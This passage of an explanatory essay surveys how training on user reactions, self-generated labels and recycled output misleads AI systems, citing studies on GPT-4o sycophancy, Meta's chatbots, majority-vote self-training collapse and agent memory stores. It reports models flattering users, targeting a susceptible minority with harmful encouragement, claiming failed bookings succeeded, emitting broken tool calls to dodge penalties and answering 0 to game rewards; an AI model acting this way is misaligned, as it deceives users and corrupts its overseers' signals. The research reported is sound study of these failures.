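Nothing in this account suggests that the A/B tests were badly run. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between two versions, as long as the people in one group don't affect those in the other. It can show that an update increased approval, but not whether the increase came from better answers or flattery. The tests' measures also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to attract favourable ratings could be expected to do well. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were separate evidence, because they came from comparing the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles,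 while the ratings recorded only whether users were pleased.

OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs reward, so how much it contributed is uncertain. The company's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said it would block future releases over behavioural concerns even if A/B tests looked good.

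In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if users come to regret advice that pleased them at first, but not if they never regret it, as with Bob and his conspiracy theories.

### Meta's failed version and four biases

Meta met the same difficulty with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models for these characters. The stated goal was engagement, measured as *breadth* (how regularly people used the product during a week) and *depth* (how much they used it if they used it at all). Seven of the eight models released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% in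 breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception. It left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%. Yet before its release, a reward model trained on conversations from user traffic had rated its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, when 50 to 65% was typical. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, rated the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the first reward model overrated. One visible symptom was a surge in emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The threshold is a rule of thumb from a handful of releases, but the disagreement between the reward models was a useful signal that one model alone could not have provided.

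Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 61% of that month's comparisons from interactive chats, but on only 50% of October's, which is no better than guessing. Both the chatbot and its users may have changed between the two months. A reward model's high score on older data was a poor predictor of how well it would judge the next chatbot.

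The researchers also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to continue the conversation. They named four biases that made these unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning:

| Bias | What happens in the data | What a model trained on it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users ignore an early clarifying question and reward the final answer | To give long answers instead of asking |
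| Ending bias | Users give a thumbs-up as they leave, when pleasantries are common | To flatter and say goodbye |
| Inconsistent ratios | Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have a different share of positive reactions from others | To recognise the activity instead of judging the reply |
| Confounding context | The user's mood in earlier turns affects the reaction to the latest one | To score the mood instead of the reply |

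All four concern when and where people react, so they can arise even if no reply changes anyone's mind. Collecting more reactions isn't enough to remove them. A million more thumbs-up from people leaving a conversation would make the estimate more precise but leave the ending bias in place.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Nie and colleagues use predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate replies. The current models write several replies to a real prompt, a set of scores ranks them, and the best one joins the training data if it is good enough. This limits how far one round can shift the training data. For example, if 1% of candidates are flattering and the ranking always puts flattering replies first, picking the best of four makes 3.9% of the chosen replies flattering.

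The limit is weaker over many rounds, because each new model writes the next set of candidates. If each model reproduced the data it was trained on, flattery would rise to 15% in the second round, 47% in the third and 92% in the fourth. Ranking therefore slows the drift but doesn't change its direction. The rest of the score can change it, and at Meta the main component is a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.

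The chatbot's earlier outputs also entered training through the prompts, which were real conversations containing replies from previous versions. In one experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis in a reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this rise to the chatbot imitating the style of the earlier turns, and they began cleaning the prompts as well as the reward.

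### Finding the users who can be swayed

A model usually has little information about an annotator, but users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their feedback can learn to treat them differently according to what wins their approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

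In the first of four settings, which involved therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. In the second, which involved politics, users liked replies that agreed with them. In the third, a booking tool failed where users couldn't see it, and they disliked hearing about errors. In the fourth, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the model's later replies more highly.

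Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the risks of dangerous choices. The behaviour itself is not very surprising, since the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward it, and they call the last setting unrealistic. But the results do show that the original safety training gave little protection once harmful behaviour earned a reward.

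The more important result came from the therapy setting when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to them and still behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It identified these users from background details in the conversation, and could do so even when those details did not describe them as gullible. Treating the two groups differently gets more approval than treating everyone the same, so ordinary personalisation and this kind of targeting come from the same incentive.

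Average approval would hardly reveal harmful encouragement of a small group of susceptible users. If such encouragement raised approval among the susceptible 2% from 20% to 90%, overall approval would rise by 1.4 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. In the experiment, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

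Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests, making the problem harder to detect. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it backfired. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the lies it could detect but missed this subtler tactic, so training still rewarded it.

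The researchers found similar behaviour after training Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are far behind current ones, and the experiments can't show how many real users would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough, and the 2% result supports them, as long as the minority's conversations contain clues to who they are.

### Evidence from real people

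Studies published in 2026 show that these reactions also occur outside simulations. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) compared 11 language models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than the people did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the community had decided that the poster had, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

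Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where the Reddit community had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot were 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated affirming replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the source for similar advice.

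In the imagined disputes, the reply with the higher rating contradicted the community's verdict, so a developer who took ratings as evidence of sound advice would have updated in the wrong direction. These disputes were chosen because GPT-4o had sided with the person at fault, so the result doesn't mean that ratings are misleading for advice in general. The real conflicts had no independent verdict, and some participants may have been right. The experiments also compared affirmation only with disapproval, and people may have disliked being criticised as much as they liked being affirmed.

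Random assignment still shows that the replies caused both the change in judgement and the higher ratings. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It used an automated classifier to flag conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for each kind of harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

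When there were signs that harm had occurred, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more positive ratings than average. Ratings were much lower where the chatbot had led people to act or judge in ways that weren't their own. Users in these conversations often expressed regret, for instance over sending a message the chatbot had drafted. Users can penalise a mistake only after they recognise it, and people who have come to believe something false usually haven't recognised the mistake.

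These data are observational. Each rating covers a whole conversation, only some people give ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The pattern did hold within every subject area, so warmer ratings for personal topics don't fully explain it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (or reward model) that Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts did not much change the rate of disempowering replies. The broader reward seems to have removed most of the preference for such replies found in the raw ratings, but it didn't create a preference against them.

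### Uses that survive the objections

User reactions remain the best evidence of whether users find a chatbot's replies too long, its tone irritating or its refusals needless. Developers can learn these preferences from reactions without assuming that users have checked any facts, but preferences that the chatbot itself created pose the problem that Carroll and colleagues described.

Complaints are also more robust evidence than praise. In the earlier example of a chatbot that became more persuasive, approvals were at first 2.7 times as likely for right answers as for wrong ones, but only 1.2 times as likely after the change. Rejections were at first 3.5 times as likely for wrong answers as for right ones (70% against 20%), and still 2.5 times as likely afterwards (25% against 10%). They fell from 45% of answers to 17.5%, but each one was still worth investigating. OpenAI likewise found that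 a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong. The exception is when users dislike an answer for bad reasons. For example, Meta's heart-predicting reward model tended to penalise justified refusals.

A/B tests are still a good way to measure how a change affects users' reactions, but a release decision also needs evidence that the model's charm can't affect, such as tests with known answers. The same applies in training. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for replies that score well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. They haven't tested this, but it would stop a chatbot from making up for a poor answer with a warm goodbye.

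Reactions are most informative when users can check the output before they react. A programmer can run code before deciding whether to keep it, so the decision depends on more than how convincing the code looked. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, training on live use made programmers keep the model's edits 2.28% more often and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Even so, the model found ways to avoid bad reactions without writing better code. It learned to produce broken tool calls, which escaped the penalty for a bad edit, and to put off editing by asking unnecessary questions. Neither this signal nor the thumbs-up used for training at Meta measured whether a question was needed. Training on thumbs-up instead discouraged clarifying questions, because users rewarded only the final answer.

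## Training on labels and text that the model produced

Developers can also train a model on material that a model produced, without involving reviewers or users. Sometimes they do this on purpose, by having a model grade its own answers to practice questions. It can also happen unintentionally, because developers collect training data from the web, which already contains text and images from earlier models.

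### When the most common answer becomes the label

A model can practise mathematics without an answer key by trying each question many times. The training program takes the most common final answer as a *pseudo-label*, a training label that comes from the model itself instead of from a person or an external check. Attempts that match it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The most common answer is usually right more often than a single attempt, because slips tend to lead to many different wrong answers, while correct reasoning leads to the same answer each time.

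The most common answer can still be wrong. Suppose that on one question a model gives the wrong answer A 40% of the time, the right answer B 35% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. With enough attempts, A wins the vote and earns a reward of 1. If each round of training also penalizes changes from the model at the start of that round, with strength β = 1, the reward multiplies the odds of A by e, or about 2.7, each time. Over four rounds, A's share rises from 40% to 64%, 83%, 93% and then 97%, while B's falls below 2%.

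This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If B had started at 40%, it would have risen to 97% in the same way. The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.97 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether the model has learned the right answer. When two answers are nearly tied, a small sample can put either ahead, and chance then determines which one wins, much as in Pólya's urn.

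In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, with 32 attempts at each problem. On two of their three sets of training problems, the model became about as good at unfamiliar competition problems as one trained with the true answers. On the third and largest set, accuracy rose equally fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed.

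The reward jumped at the same moment. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question. Longer training on one of the other sets ended in a similar collapse. The runs included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but its strength was only 0.001. Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, which brings back a little of the outside evidence the method was meant to do without.

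A model rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers can earn the full reward by giving the same answer on every attempt. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could fool majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, describe a run in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, did this with science problems. Its test results improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it answered 0 to every problem and received a reward of 1.0. In one printed example, it still correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer.

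Such collapses are common but not universal. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models. When Rahman and colleagues tested models as their developers had released them, only those with extra mathematical training improved. A Llama model that had failed also improved after the researchers trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions. The text and solutions came from outside the loop, so much of the method's success depends on the model's earlier training.

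### Why wrong labels can still teach the right lesson

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that training a model on its own majority votes can turn a wrong majority answer into a right one, which should never happen if each question is considered alone. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would be expected by chance from resampling the untrained model. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that were right before training became wrong.

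All questions share the same parameters, and each training step changes those parameters by the sum of the updates from every question in the batch. Wilson and colleagues found that at ordinary batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answer to its own question, and wrong labels matter only if many of them shift the parameters in the same direction.

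Suppose 256 questions each push the model one unit in a useful direction, and 77 of them have wrong labels that each add a push of three units. If the wrong pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is about 3 × √77, or 26 units, against 256 units of useful movement. If they all point in the same wrong direction, they add up to 231 units, nearly as much as the useful movement. Larger batches help only in the first case, where the total error grows with the square root of the number of questions rather than in proportion to it.

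Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels in two ways and comparing the resulting direction of movement with the one the true labels produced. On their measure, 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.

| Source of the reward | Attempts with the wrong reward | Direction compared with true labels |
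|---|---|---|
| True labels, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels, flipped at random | 31% | 1.04 |
| True labels, flipped by a shared rule about length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True labels, flipped by a shared rule about length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

The shared rule withheld rewards from the longest right attempts and gave them to the shortest wrong ones, so every error trained the model to write less. These errors ruined the direction of training, which random errors at the same rate left intact. Majority voting's errors behaved like the random ones. Even on 76 questions where the majority was wrong, training on the whole batch made a right answer more likely in 82% of cases.

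Experiments by Rahman and colleagues partly support this. They replaced some true labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models training on mathematics and science kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels replaced, but Llama models deteriorated once 50% were replaced and, on mathematics, learned the false labels almost as easily as the true ones.

Bara's limit still holds here, since the votes contain no information about mathematics beyond what was already in the model and the questions. Training makes the model apply its knowledge more consistently. For example, a model that usually handles fractions correctly can earn rewards for doing so on a hundred problems, and may then handle them correctly on a problem it used to get wrong. The results on MATH-500, a standard test, fit this explanation. Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single attempt by 23.7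 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points gained by training on true labels. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on true labels.

These findings are compatible with the collapses. Wilson and colleagues trained one model for about 20 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy fall only after hundreds. Over the nine steps Wilson and colleagues tracked, the errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Answering 0 to every problem is also an extreme case of a shared error, since each question then pushes the model towards the same habit. Once such a habit becomes common enough to win votes, the cancelling of errors that protected the early steps should fail, although nobody has yet measured this during a run that collapsed.

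The condition also suggests that majority voting is risky when a popular misconception produces the same mistake on many questions, or when training reuses the same questions, letting errors on them build up. Varied, fresh questions reduce the second risk but not the first.

### Checking the vote with a program

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a check to the vote. A second language model, the verifier, turns the calculation in each attempt into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the attempt's final answer, that attempt's vote counts several times. A weight of five worked best for one of the main models. The reward then goes to attempts whose answers match the winner of the weighted vote.

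The verifier was not very accurate. Its verdicts on attempts by the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were correct 73% of the time. It passed about half of the correct attempts, and only 39% of the attempts it passed were correct. These figures imply that it also passed about a fifth of the wrong attempts, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, close to that of the reviewer who approved 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones.

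Such a weak signal can still change the result of a vote. Suppose 30 of 64 attempts give the wrong answer A, 20 give the right answer B, and the rest are scattered among other answers. An ordinary vote chooses A. If the verifier passes 6 of the 30 and 10 of the 20, and each attempt that passes counts as five votes, A gets 24 + 6 × 5 = 54 votes and B gets 10 + 10 × 5 = 60. Liao and colleagues found that this extra weight was more reliable than discarding every attempt that failed verification, which would trust the verifier more than it deserves.

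The weighted vote beat the ordinary one in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three sets of mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the researchers also varied who did the checking on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems:

| How the training labels are chosen | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 15.8% |
| Weighted vote, the model checks itself | 16.7% |
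| Weighted vote, a separate coding model checks without running code | 18.3% |
| Weighted vote, the coding model runs code | 20.8% |
| Weighted vote, a larger coding model runs code | 21.7% |

The smaller coding model could solve only 1.7% of these problems itself, so it can't have helped just by being better at mathematics. Its different training and the Python interpreter seem to have helped it catch mistakes that the first model would repeat when checking its own work. But the evidence that a separate verifier helps is mixed. Two other models did almost as well when they checked their own attempts with code as when the coding model checked them (16.9% against 17.1%, and 39.8% against 40.0%). AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so a difference of one point means little.

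The gain was much larger on logic puzzles where some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The verifier translated each solution into formal constraints, and a solver tested whether the constraints were consistent. Accuracy rose from 52% to 79% with this check but fell to 49% with ordinary voting.

A program can confirm a mistake if the verifier copies the mistake into the program's code, because Python will multiply the wrong numbers correctly. If answer A came from a misreading that the verifier shared, all 30 attempts that gave A could pass, and A would win by 150 votes to 60. A verifier can also be too weak to help. When the coding model had only half a billion parameters, the labels became less stable than under ordinary voting.

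### Variance lost at every generation

In the second route, a model produces text or images that end up in the training set of the next model. The simplest version uses a Gaussian, a bell curve described by its mean and variance. Someone fits a Gaussian to *n* data points, draws *n* new points from it, fits another Gaussian to those, and repeats.

Let the current curve have mean μ and variance σ², and let *x̄* be the average of the new sample. The usual estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from *x̄*. The sum of the squared distances satisfies

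Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² = Σ(*xᵢ* − μ)² − *n*(*x̄* − μ)².

The first term on the right has the expected value *n*σ². The average of *n* points has variance σ²/*n*, so the last term has the expected value σ². The expected sum is therefore (*n* − 1)σ², and dividing by *n* gives

expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance.

Some variance disappears in each generation because the points lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. With 100 points per generation, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 generations. With 10,000 points per generation, 99% would remain after 100 generations.

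Each generation's mean differs from the previous one by a random amount, and nothing corrects the difference. After 100 generations, these differences give the mean a variance of 0.63σ², equal to the variance the curve has lost. The fitted curve is narrower than the original and probably centered in the wrong place, yet each generation fits its own training data well.

The 37% is also an average over many runs, raised by a few that keep a large variance. A typical run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, as statisticians often do, removes the bias, but a typical run still keeps only about 36%.

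Shrinking variance affects rare cases most. In the original curve, about 1 point in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% and the mean stays in place, only about 1 in 1.4 million lies that far from it. A language model would similarly lose unusual phrasings, minority dialects and facts that appear on few pages.

This gradual degradation is known as *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which studied models that learn mainly or entirely from their predecessors' output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers usually add new data to the old instead of replacing it, and that the error then stays bounded.

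The Gaussian also shows why accumulation helps. If each generation adds *n* generated points to a growing pool, the second batch makes up half of the pool, the third a third of it, and so on. Each new batch moves the average by a smaller amount. The variance of the fitted mean around the truth then cannot exceed

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.64σ²/*n*.

With *n* = 100, this is 1.6% of the original variance. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that under accumulation, too, the fitted curve's expected loss of variance equals the variance of its mean, so the curve keeps more than 98% of its variance on average, however many generations follow. But its mean never becomes more accurate than the first 100 real points made it, because even a billion generated points add no new evidence.

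### How much new real data is enough

Each new collection of web data contains both fresh human work and generated material, and nobody can separate the two perfectly. Turgeman and Tirer therefore analyse a Gaussian that is refitted each round to all the data collected so far, with real and generated points treated alike. For each round, they multiply the real share of the new batch by the batch's share of the whole pool. They find that the estimate converges to the true distribution if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit.

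Any fixed share of real data satisfies the condition, even 1%. A shrinking share can also satisfy it if it shrinks slowly enough. With batches of constant size, a share that falls like 1/ln *t* by round *t* is enough, while one that falls like 1/√*t* is not. In the second case, batches of ten would still bring in about 2,000 real points over the first 10,000 rounds, and more would keep arriving without end. Someone who used only those points would eventually find the truth, but when they are mixed into a pool with far more generated points, they arrive too late to correct it.

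Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. If more than half of each batch is real, the average squared error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone. With less than half, the error falls more slowly, at the rate Hardt found for a growing pool of real and generated text, so with 10% real data, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data. In the simulations, which began with 20 real points, the error of the mean rose at first, by 25% with 10% real data and by 62% with 1%. A developer who stopped at that stage would see collapse, even though the process converges in theory.

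Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on small photographs. With no new real images, its output never improved on the first generation, but quality stayed within bounds. With any fixed share of new real images, quality remained better than at the start, and a larger share always gave better results. When generated images dominated, improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. The researchers suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

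The theory assumes that the true curve is a fixed Gaussian and that the model samples exactly from its fitted curve. The reassuring result about tiny shares of real data may therefore not apply to systems that sharpen their probabilities before sampling, because sharpening makes real data less effective.

### What a filter adds

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it, keeping the proofs that a checker accepts, the programs that pass their tests or the answers that another model rates highly. The filter can supply information that the model lacked, so training on the filtered output can teach the model something new even though it wrote all of the data.

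The information gained from a filter depends on how differently it treats right and wrong outputs. Suppose two filters each pass 90% of right answers, and that of every 100 wrong answers, 60 come from a misconception and 40 from careless slips. The first filter catches 90% of both kinds of error, so it passes 10 of the 100 wrong answers, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 90/10 = 9. The second filter shares the misconception, so it passes all 60 of those answers and 4 of the slips, which gives a ratio of 90/64, or about 1.4. Running the second filter several times would catch more slips, but it would still pass the 60 answers that come from the misconception.

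In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training methods, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. A copy of the generator is therefore a poor filter, even if it is excellent at catching slips. Formal proof checkers such as Lean are much more independent, because they accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules that don't depend on the model's beliefs. But they check only the statement they are given, so someone still has to make sure it is the one they meant to prove.

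A filter also adds information only about what it measures. If people post the generated pictures they find most attractive, a model trained on those pictures learns about their taste, but not about whether the anatomy is correct, unless people noticed errors when choosing.

A good filter can become inadequate even if it doesn't change. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them, store those that pass and retrain on the store, and it describes a *contamination trap*. For example, a system might generate 1,000 candidates per round, 300 of them false, and use a filter that passes 90% of true candidates and 1% of false ones.

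| | Early round | Late round |
|---|---|---|
| New true candidates among 1,000 | 200 | 2 |
| New true candidates that pass | 180 | 1.8 |
| False candidates that pass | 3 | 3 |
| True share of what the system adds | 98% | 38% |

The remaining candidates repeat discoveries already in the store. In both rounds, a true candidate is 90 times as likely to pass as a false one, but new truths have become a hundred times rarer. To keep its additions 98% true, the checker would have to cut its false-pass rate from 1% to 0.01%. A system can therefore pass an early audit and still fill its store with errors later, when the easy discoveries have run out.

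Even a perfect checker can judge only what the generator produces. In the retraining model that Avestimehr and colleagues study, stored items become more probable in the next round. If each round multiplies the odds of a stored item against an undiscovered one by e^0.1, or about 1.1, those odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, after 100 rounds. The system may then stop finding new truths, even though everything it has stored is true.

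Their remedy is to anchor each update to a fixed base distribution, such as the original pre-trained model. In each round, the anchor removes part of the advantage that stored items have built up. With an anchor as strong as the reinforcement in this example, the advantage levels off at a factor of e, about 2.7, and the model can still find undiscovered items. The anchor preserves the original model's range but doesn't extend it, so an output that the base model could never produce has to come from another source, such as a person or a deliberate search.

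### Recognising generated text

A record of where data came from, known as its *provenance*, would let developers separate their models' output from other data. In simulations by Turgeman and Tirer, a pool of a million points, of which about 100,000 were real, gave an estimate of the mean only as accurate as one from about 100 real points. Perfect detection made the data roughly a thousand times as informative about the mean.

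Google faced this problem before modern chatbots existed. Its translation system learned from web pages that appeared in two languages, and some of those pages contained translations that Google had produced. *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction with an Application in Statistical Machine Translation* (Venugopal et al., 2011) describes a solution. A translation system usually has several candidate translations of nearly equal quality, and the watermark makes it favour those that produce a particular pattern under a fixed mathematical function. Google can test for this pattern, though readers can't see it.

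Suppose, for simplicity, that the function assigns each possible sentence a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin, and that the system chooses between two equally good translations. It picks one with a 1 whenever it can, so 75% of its sentences have a 1, compared with 50% of other sentences. A single sentence with a 1 is weak evidence that the system produced it, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. In a document of 100 sentences, a rule that flags 63 or more 1s would wrongly flag about 0.6% of other documents and miss about 0.3% of Google's.

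Such a watermark identifies only the output of systems that use it. It also weakens when people rewrite the text, since each changed sentence is as likely to have a 0 as a 1.

Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on style. A detector that OpenAI released in 2023 recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it within months. Detectors have since improved, and Jabarian and Imas reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) that the best commercial detector they tested had error rates close to zero. Turgeman and Tirer nevertheless consider it unrealistic to separate human and AI-written text exactly. Test passages with a known author may be easier to classify than text from the web, where people edit generated text, mix it with their own and use models whose output the detector was not trained on.

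An imperfect detector can still help. Suppose 90% of the text in a new collection is generated. A detector that removes 95% of the generated text and wrongly removes 5% of the real text would leave a collection that is 32% generated. Most of the data would then be real, and in that case the error falls about as fast as it does with real data alone. With the error rates of OpenAI's 2023 detector, 88% of the remaining text would still be generated.

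This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes don't depend on the text's subject or author. A detector that mostly discards plain, formulaic human writing would leave a skewed sample of human text, and collecting more of it would not correct the skew. The generated text that the detector misses is also likely to be the text that most resembles human writing, so the errors in it may be the hardest to notice.

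Whether a person or a model wrote a text is also only a rough guide to how much new information a model can learn from it. A published machine translation that a translator has corrected contains outside information, although most of the watermark may survive. When someone restates a chatbot's false claim in their own words, they add no outside information, and neither a watermark check nor a style detector is likely to flag the text.

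## Agents that read what they wrote or observe what they changed

An agent can mistake its own output for evidence while it works, without anyone retraining the model. When a new task begins, a search step copies notes that seem relevant from the agent's memory into the model's input, next to emails, web pages and test results.

Suppose an agent orders parts for a factory. Based on an ambiguous email, there is a 60% chance that a supplier delivers within five days, but the agent notes "delivery takes five days". It uses the note to write a purchasing plan and then summarises the plan, so the figure now appears in three documents. If the agent treats each one as an independent report that is three times as likely if the figure is right as if it is wrong, its confidence rises from 60% to 82%, 93% and then 98%. The correct probability is still 60%, because all three documents are based on the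 same email.

The extra confidence also makes the guess harder to correct. Suppose the agent reads an invoice that is six times as likely if delivery takes longer than it guessed. The probability that the guess is right should fall from 60% to 20%. Because the agent starts from 98%, it is still 87% sure after reading the invoice and may dismiss it as an exception.

### A store that fills with its own answers

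*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* measures how far such a loop can go. The researchers gave agents a store of records about an invented fact, such as a figure for a fictional company, so that no model could know the answer from training. Each store began with ten records. In the main experiment, nine had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight randomly chosen records, answered a plain question about the fact, and added its answer to the store. The store was *append-only*, meaning records were never removed.

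Five small open models completed 220 runs. More than half of the final store was false in 173 runs, less than a third was false in 39, and the other eight fell in between. On average, 79% of the final store was false, but only 8% of runs came within ten points of that average.

Two runs of the same model show how small the initial difference can be. In both, seven of the first eight records were false. In one run, the model still answered correctly at first, and it gave the right answer 148 times out of 150. In the other, it began by repeating the falsehood and did so 146 times. By the end, 7% of the records in the first store were false, compared with 99% in the second. A store like the second contains 159 false records and one true one, although the outside evidence is still only nine to one against the truth.

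Pólya's urn can settle on any share, but these stores mostly ended near one extreme or the other, partly because models copied the falsehood more often when they read more false records. When the researchers replaced the model with a biased coin that ignored the records, as many as 38% of runs ended in the middle range. They could not fully explain the split. They calculated that four of the five models should on average have drifted towards the truth, but most of those models' runs ended with mostly false records.

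### How much copying is too much

The researchers measured how often each model repeated the falsehood after reading a given number of false records. To see when copying makes a store worse, suppose a store holds ten records, one of them false, and the agent reads eight at random. It sees the false record 80% of the time. If it then copies that record with probability *c*, its next answer is false with probability 0.8*c*. The false share is expected to rise only if 0.8*c* is above the current 10%, so *c* must be greater than one in eight. The threshold is the same in a larger store with one false record among *n*, where 8*c*/*n* must be greater than 1/*n*. In general, the threshold is one divided by the number of records the agent reads.

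The threshold also worked on real facts. The researchers took 36 questions about capitals from Wikidata, a public database, and used another real capital as the false answer to each. In runs that started 10% false, they checked whether a model's copying was above or below the threshold, which gave the right direction of drift in 353 of 360 runs. The match shows that copying accounts for the drift, but it isn't a forecast, because they measured copying in the same runs.

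A separate test with invented facts was closer to a forecast. The copying rates from half of the topics predicted how often stores on the other half would end mostly false, with an average error of about 7 to 8 percentage points. Predictions from only three topics were off by 28 points, and the errors never overstated the risk. Anyone using this threshold on a real agent needs to observe the agent on many topics.

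Prior knowledge gave some protection. When all eight records were false, models repeated the falsehood 41% of the time for the facts they knew best, 71% for the facts they knew least well, and 100% for invented facts.

Stronger models were not safer. The researchers had predicted that when the store started 90% false, fewer than half of the stronger models' runs would end with it mostly false, but 14 of GPT-4o's 20 runs and all 20 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did. Both models are well behind those of late 2026. Their first answers were also reasonable, since a reader who knows nothing else should side with nine records against one. The result for Gemma 3 27B, one of the small open models, is more worrying, because half of its 20 runs ended with a mostly false store even when only one record in ten was false at the start.

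### Early checks, majority filters and labels

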